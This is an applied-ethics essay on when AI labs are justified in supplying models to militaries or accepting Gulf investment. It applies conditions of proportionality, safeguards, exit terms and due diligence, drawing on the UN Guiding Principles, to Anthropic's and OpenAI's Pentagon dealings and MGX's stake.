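Suppose a country is defending itself against an invasion, and its army asks an AI lab for a model that tracks incoming missiles and warns the towns in their path. The lab expects the warnings to save 200 lives. It also expects some artillery units to use the model carelessly and wrongly kill 10 civilians. No other product would do the job, the army has accepted limits on the model's worst uses, and the contract states when the lab will withdraw. Supplying the model seems justified, though the lab would still owe something to the families of the 10.

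The good that a contribution does must be large enough to justify the harm. Suppose that supplying a model to an army would help to kill 10 people, and the only benefit would be a lower fuel bill. The lab should refuse, even if the model was certain to work and nothing else would save the fuel.

A contribution is justified only if there is **no less harmful way** to achieve the same good. Suppose the lab could sell the warning system without the functions that the artillery units misuse. The system would still save the same 200 people, and the 10 civilians would live. A lab can easily miss this option if it compares signing the contract only with refusing it.

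**The contribution must have a real chance of success.** A poor chance already shrinks the expected good, which the first condition covers, but a separate condition is needed because a big enough prize can make almost any chance seem worth taking. A one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people is worth 8,000 lives in expectation. By this reasoning, a lab that thought it had that chance of preventing human extinction could justify contributing to thousands of deaths. Defenders of the reasoning can reply that people sensibly insure their houses against unlikely fires. But insurers have records of fires, while the lab would be making up its probability.

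**Safeguards against the worst uses.** Suppose the army refuses all limits, and there is a small chance that one of its militias will use the model to find members of an ethnic minority who are in hiding. The lab may still expect to prevent more deaths than it contributes to, but it would have no way to stop a massacre it had made easier. Safeguards can't be an absolute condition, because a big enough benefit might justify a tiny risk of even a terrible misuse, but without them the benefit has to be far larger.

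In *Business & Human Rights in the Arms Trade*, a draft briefing for investors, the law professor Tara Van Ho (2026) recommends that arms companies, including AI suppliers, train customers, provide a way to report suspected misuse, and make customers pay substantial sums if they misuse the product. Customers may say they don't want to use the product in the worst ways anyway. Security Management reports that Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, a written ban on such weapons would barely restrict it in practice, though the Pentagon also objected to a supplier setting the rules.

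**Exit terms fixed in advance.** The final condition is that the lab decides before signing what would make it leave. A deal that was sound at signing may not be sound two years later, if the invaders have gone home and the government is using the model against protesters. Without exit terms, the lab's managers can treat each new report separately and keep finding reasons to wait another month. Van Ho's checklist includes whether all of a company's contracts have human rights standards for ending them, even before a conflict starts. OpenAI says it can end its classified contract if the government breaks the terms, which doesn't help with a use that is lawful but wrong.

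John Gardner would add that an arms dealer can justify a sale by pointing to the worse sales it prevented only if preventing them was his reason for selling. Most dealers who use this defence sold the weapons for money. But it is odd to say that the lab in the example should have refused just because it wanted the fee, since the 200 people survive whatever its motive. It seems better to say that the lab did the right thing for a bad reason, and that nobody should rely on it to do so again.

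### The UN's standard for companies

The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are stricter than these conditions. They aren't legally binding on companies, but they apply to every business. *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector* (2022), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, explains how they cover military suppliers, including those whose software also has civilian uses. The Principles distinguish three ways a company can be involved in a harm. The examples below come from a 2012 UN guide.

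| The company's involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A restaurant routinely discriminates against customers because of their race | Stop, and provide a remedy |
| It contributes to the harm | An internet company gives a government data about its users, and the government uses it to prosecute dissidents | Stop contributing, use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm, and help to provide a remedy |
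| A business relationship links its operations, products or services directly to the harm | A bank lends to a company that evicts communities in breach of agreed standards | Use its leverage to prevent or reduce the harm, but it need not provide a remedy |

A company without enough leverage to change a wrongdoer's practices should try to get more, perhaps by working with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account any harm that leaving would do. It may need longer to leave if the other party supplies something essential that it can't reasonably get elsewhere. But the worse the abuse, the sooner the company must see change, and while it stays, it must be able to show what it is doing about the problem.

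Under the guide, a company also can't offset harm to human rights in one area by doing good in another, so a lab can't excuse its part in a wrongful strike by pointing to its safety research. The rule is sensible for companies, which are bad at judging how much good they do. But taken strictly, the duty to stop contributing might require the lab in the invasion example to withdraw its model until it could prevent the careless shelling, which seems wrong because 200 people might die in the meantime. One could read the rule more leniently, since the warnings and the shelling come from the same contract and the lab therefore isn't using good in one area to offset harm in another.

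Contributing to a harm is often hard to distinguish from only being linked to it. Van Ho would look first at how much power the company has over the harm and whether it can end its involvement, and then at how severe and predictable the harm was and what the company did to prevent it. On this test, a lab that sold an army a targeting tool with few precautions probably contributes to the wrongful strikes that follow, while a lab whose customer secretly broke a well-enforced ban may only be linked to them. A company's responsibility can also grow if it learns of a problem and does nothing.

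The Principles are less helpful on Gulf investment. Their finance examples are about money going to a wrongdoer, whereas Anthropic received money from one. The commentary mentions investors among the parties a company might deal with, but Anthropic's products have no obvious link to the jailing of an Emirati dissident. The link would be direct if Emirati security services used Claude to find him. The commentary also says that people may call a company complicit if it seems to benefit from someone else's abuse. This is closer to what critics of the investment have in mind, although most of Abu Dhabi's fortune comes from oil.

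Van Ho could not name any arms company that meets its responsibilities. She wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic might become a model for the others if it won its case against the Pentagon. That is rather generous, because the case was mainly about two bans that leave most foreigners unprotected, and the Principles expect a company to consider everyone its product might harm. The appeals court has since ruled against Anthropic. Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). If other courts follow that reasoning, a supplier may hesitate to build safeguards into the model.

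### What a supplier must try to find out

Not knowing about a wrong excuses a supplier only if it made a reasonable effort to find out. Under the Guiding Principles, before a company signs a deal, it should work out whom the deal might harm. It should consult those people or, if it can't, independent experts such as human rights defenders. It should reassess the risks as circumstances change.

Van Ho would ask, among other things, whether the customer has invaded another country in breach of the UN Charter in the past 15 years, and whether credible sources have accused it of torture or indiscriminate attacks. The company should act on any credible report that passes what she calls the "laugh test", meaning the allegation isn't too outrageous to be plausible, rather than wait for proof beyond reasonable doubt. A lab that signed with the Pentagon in late February 2026 would almost certainly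 have known about the Caracas raid eight weeks earlier.

Her questions flag a great many customers because they count "significant economic inequality" as a sign of high risk. They are more useful for deciding when to look more closely at a customer than when to refuse one.

A company can't avoid this work by relying on the government's approval. The UN Working Group points out that governments kept approving arms exports for the war in Yemen even after UN investigators found that some of the Saudi-led coalition's airstrikes may have been war crimes. A lab that sells to its own government has even less reason to treat approval as a safeguard, because the official who approves the use works for the customer.

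If a lab's model runs on a classified network and helps plan a wrongful strike, the lab can fairly be excused for not knowing about that strike, but not for failing to expect that some strikes would be wrongful. Because the lab agreed to work in secrecy, the resulting ignorance isn't a full excuse. Secrecy also makes it harder for reporters, courts and victims to catch mistakes, so a lab should require a stronger reason before it signs a classified contract.

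A lab could reduce the problem by negotiating for staff with security clearance to watch how the customer uses the model, as OpenAI says it has done. It could also ask the customer to report any investigation into a strike that involved the model. Both steps would make it harder for the lab to plead ignorance later, so a lab that cared mainly about its excuses would prefer to see as little as possible. This is a good reason to treat avoidable ignorance as no excuse at all. Vague contracts can also make it easier for a lab to overlook its role. Pauer-Studer quotes Kutz's point that a vague description of a joint project helps people keep their own part separate in their minds, and "a variety of mission areas" is a very vague description.

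### Threats from a government

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to end Anthropic's contract, label the company a supply chain risk, and invoke the Defense Production Act. Ending the contract would have been an ordinary decision by a customer, and losing a sale isn't duress. The label was a punishment, because it could damage Anthropic's business with other companies. Invoking the Act would have been outright compulsion. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

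Legal compulsion is the best excuse of the three. Van Ho expects companies to make their own judgment about a sale unless their home government orders them to make it. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that faces conflicting demands should respect human rights as far as it can. If the government had ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without its bans, and Anthropic had lost in court, it would have had a good excuse for obeying but none for doing more than the order required, such as sending extra engineers.

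A threat of financial loss is a much weaker excuse, at least for a serious wrong. Gardner wonders whether even terrible fear could excuse someone for massacring prisoners of war. A company's fear for its revenue could excuse far less. In April the appeals court in Washington weighed the Pentagon's needs against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. But the judges were deciding whether to suspend the label during a war, not assessing duress, and most companies would consider a loss of billions serious.

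The refusal also won Anthropic some admirers. Amodei told employees that the public saw them as "the heroes" and that Anthropic was second in the App Store, according to a passage from the April order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). A start-up that got most of its income from the Pentagon would have had a better excuse for giving in.

### Pressure from competitors

Competition is different because nobody orders the lab to do anything. A lab that says it had to take a contract to keep up means that it would have fallen behind its rivals if it had refused. Whether this excuses the lab depends partly on how it entered the competition. English law denies the defence of duress to someone who freely joined a criminal gang and should have foreseen that its members might threaten him. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a rival company, and they could have foreseen that staying at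 the frontier would take enormous amounts of money.

The comparison is unfair if the lab had a good reason to enter. A doctor who volunteers in an epidemic and then has to choose which patients to treat can fairly cite the pressure she is under as an excuse, even though she chose to go. But that excuse is only as good as her reason for going. If Anthropic was right to join the race, it should have considered the pressure to raise money when it joined. If it was wrong to join, the race can't excuse what it did to stay in. Competition therefore adds little as a separate excuse, except for pressure that no founder could have predicted.

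A better version of the plea is that the labs face a collective action problem known as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs both think the world would be better if neither took Gulf money. Each rates that outcome 3. If both take the money, neither gains on the other, and each rates the outcome 2. If only one takes it, that lab pulls ahead and rates the outcome 4, while the other rates it 1. Each lab does better by taking the money whatever the other does, so both take it and end up with 2 instead of 3.

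These invented scores show why each lab is tempted, but they count only the labs' interests. Two burglars who would both rather stop stealing might face the same choice, and their victims would still have a complaint. The plea is more persuasive when a lab's own contribution is small and refusing alone would help nobody, which may be true of a minority stake. It also requires that refusing alone would be ruinous. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, so it can afford to act on some principles that its rivals don't share.

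A lab that makes this plea sincerely should want to escape the dilemma. It could publicly promise to stop taking money from autocratic governments if its main competitors did the same, and it would give up no money until they agreed. None of the labs appears to have made such a promise about Gulf capital. The lab should also ask for a binding rule, and must not lobby against one. A law would work better than a private pact, because rivals who agree to turn away a customer may break competition law. Until there is a rule, the lab should take no more of the money than it needs to keep up with its competitors.

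OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and to try to settle its dispute with Anthropic, and it said it would join a planned working group of labs and officials. But a shared rule prevents a race to the bottom only if it is stricter than what each lab would accept alone. OpenAI asked for common terms based on "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had just refused, and The Decoder wrote that the phrase left "plenty of wiggle room".

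### Three dealings against the conditions

The table applies the five conditions to Anthropic's contract work before the break, OpenAI's classified agreement of February 2026, and MGX's stake in Anthropic.

| Condition | Military contract with usage limits (Anthropic) | Military contract for all lawful purposes (OpenAI) | Passive Gulf stake (MGX in Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good large enough for the harm | Cannot tell: the benefits and most of the harms are secret | Cannot tell, for the same reason | Probably met: the lab adds little to the harm, though its part of the good is also hard to measure |
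| No less harmful way | Doubtful: a contract that excluded targeting might have kept much of the benefit | Cannot tell: the Pentagon had just rejected Anthropic's stricter terms | Plausibly met in July 2025, but not by November 2026 |
| Real chance of success | Met for useful military work; cannot tell for influence over the Pentagon | Same | Met for raising money; cannot tell whether the money made AI safer |
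| Safeguards against the worst uses | Partly met: two firm bans, but Anthropic could not see breaches | Partly met: weaker wording, but better monitoring if it works as OpenAI describes | Mostly met: the stake carries little voting power, though MGX could still have informal influence |
| Exit terms fixed in advance | Cannot tell: no published standard for leaving over a lawful but wrongful use | Partly met: OpenAI can leave if the government breaks the terms | Not met as far as the public knows, and MGX can buy more shares on Nasdaq |

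The safeguards in OpenAI's contract may be slightly stronger than their wording suggests. The company says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons policies in force when it signed, so the department can't widen the permitted uses by relaxing those policies later. But the contract still allows whatever those policies allowed at the time.

The companies and the Pentagon could resolve several of the unknowns by publishing their contracts with the operational details removed. The Guiding Principles call for companies that risk severe harm to report formally on how they address it, within the legitimate limits of commercial confidentiality. A lab could at least publish its own standard for when to withdraw without revealing military secrets.

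If a condition fails, the lab may still have an excuse. Anthropic can plead ignorance of particular strikes, though not of the general risk, and it can't plead duress because it refused to give in. OpenAI has not said that anyone threatened it before it signed, and the reasons it gave are justifications rather than excuses. Competition is the only available excuse for the Gulf stake, and it was a much stronger one in July 2025 than in November 2026.
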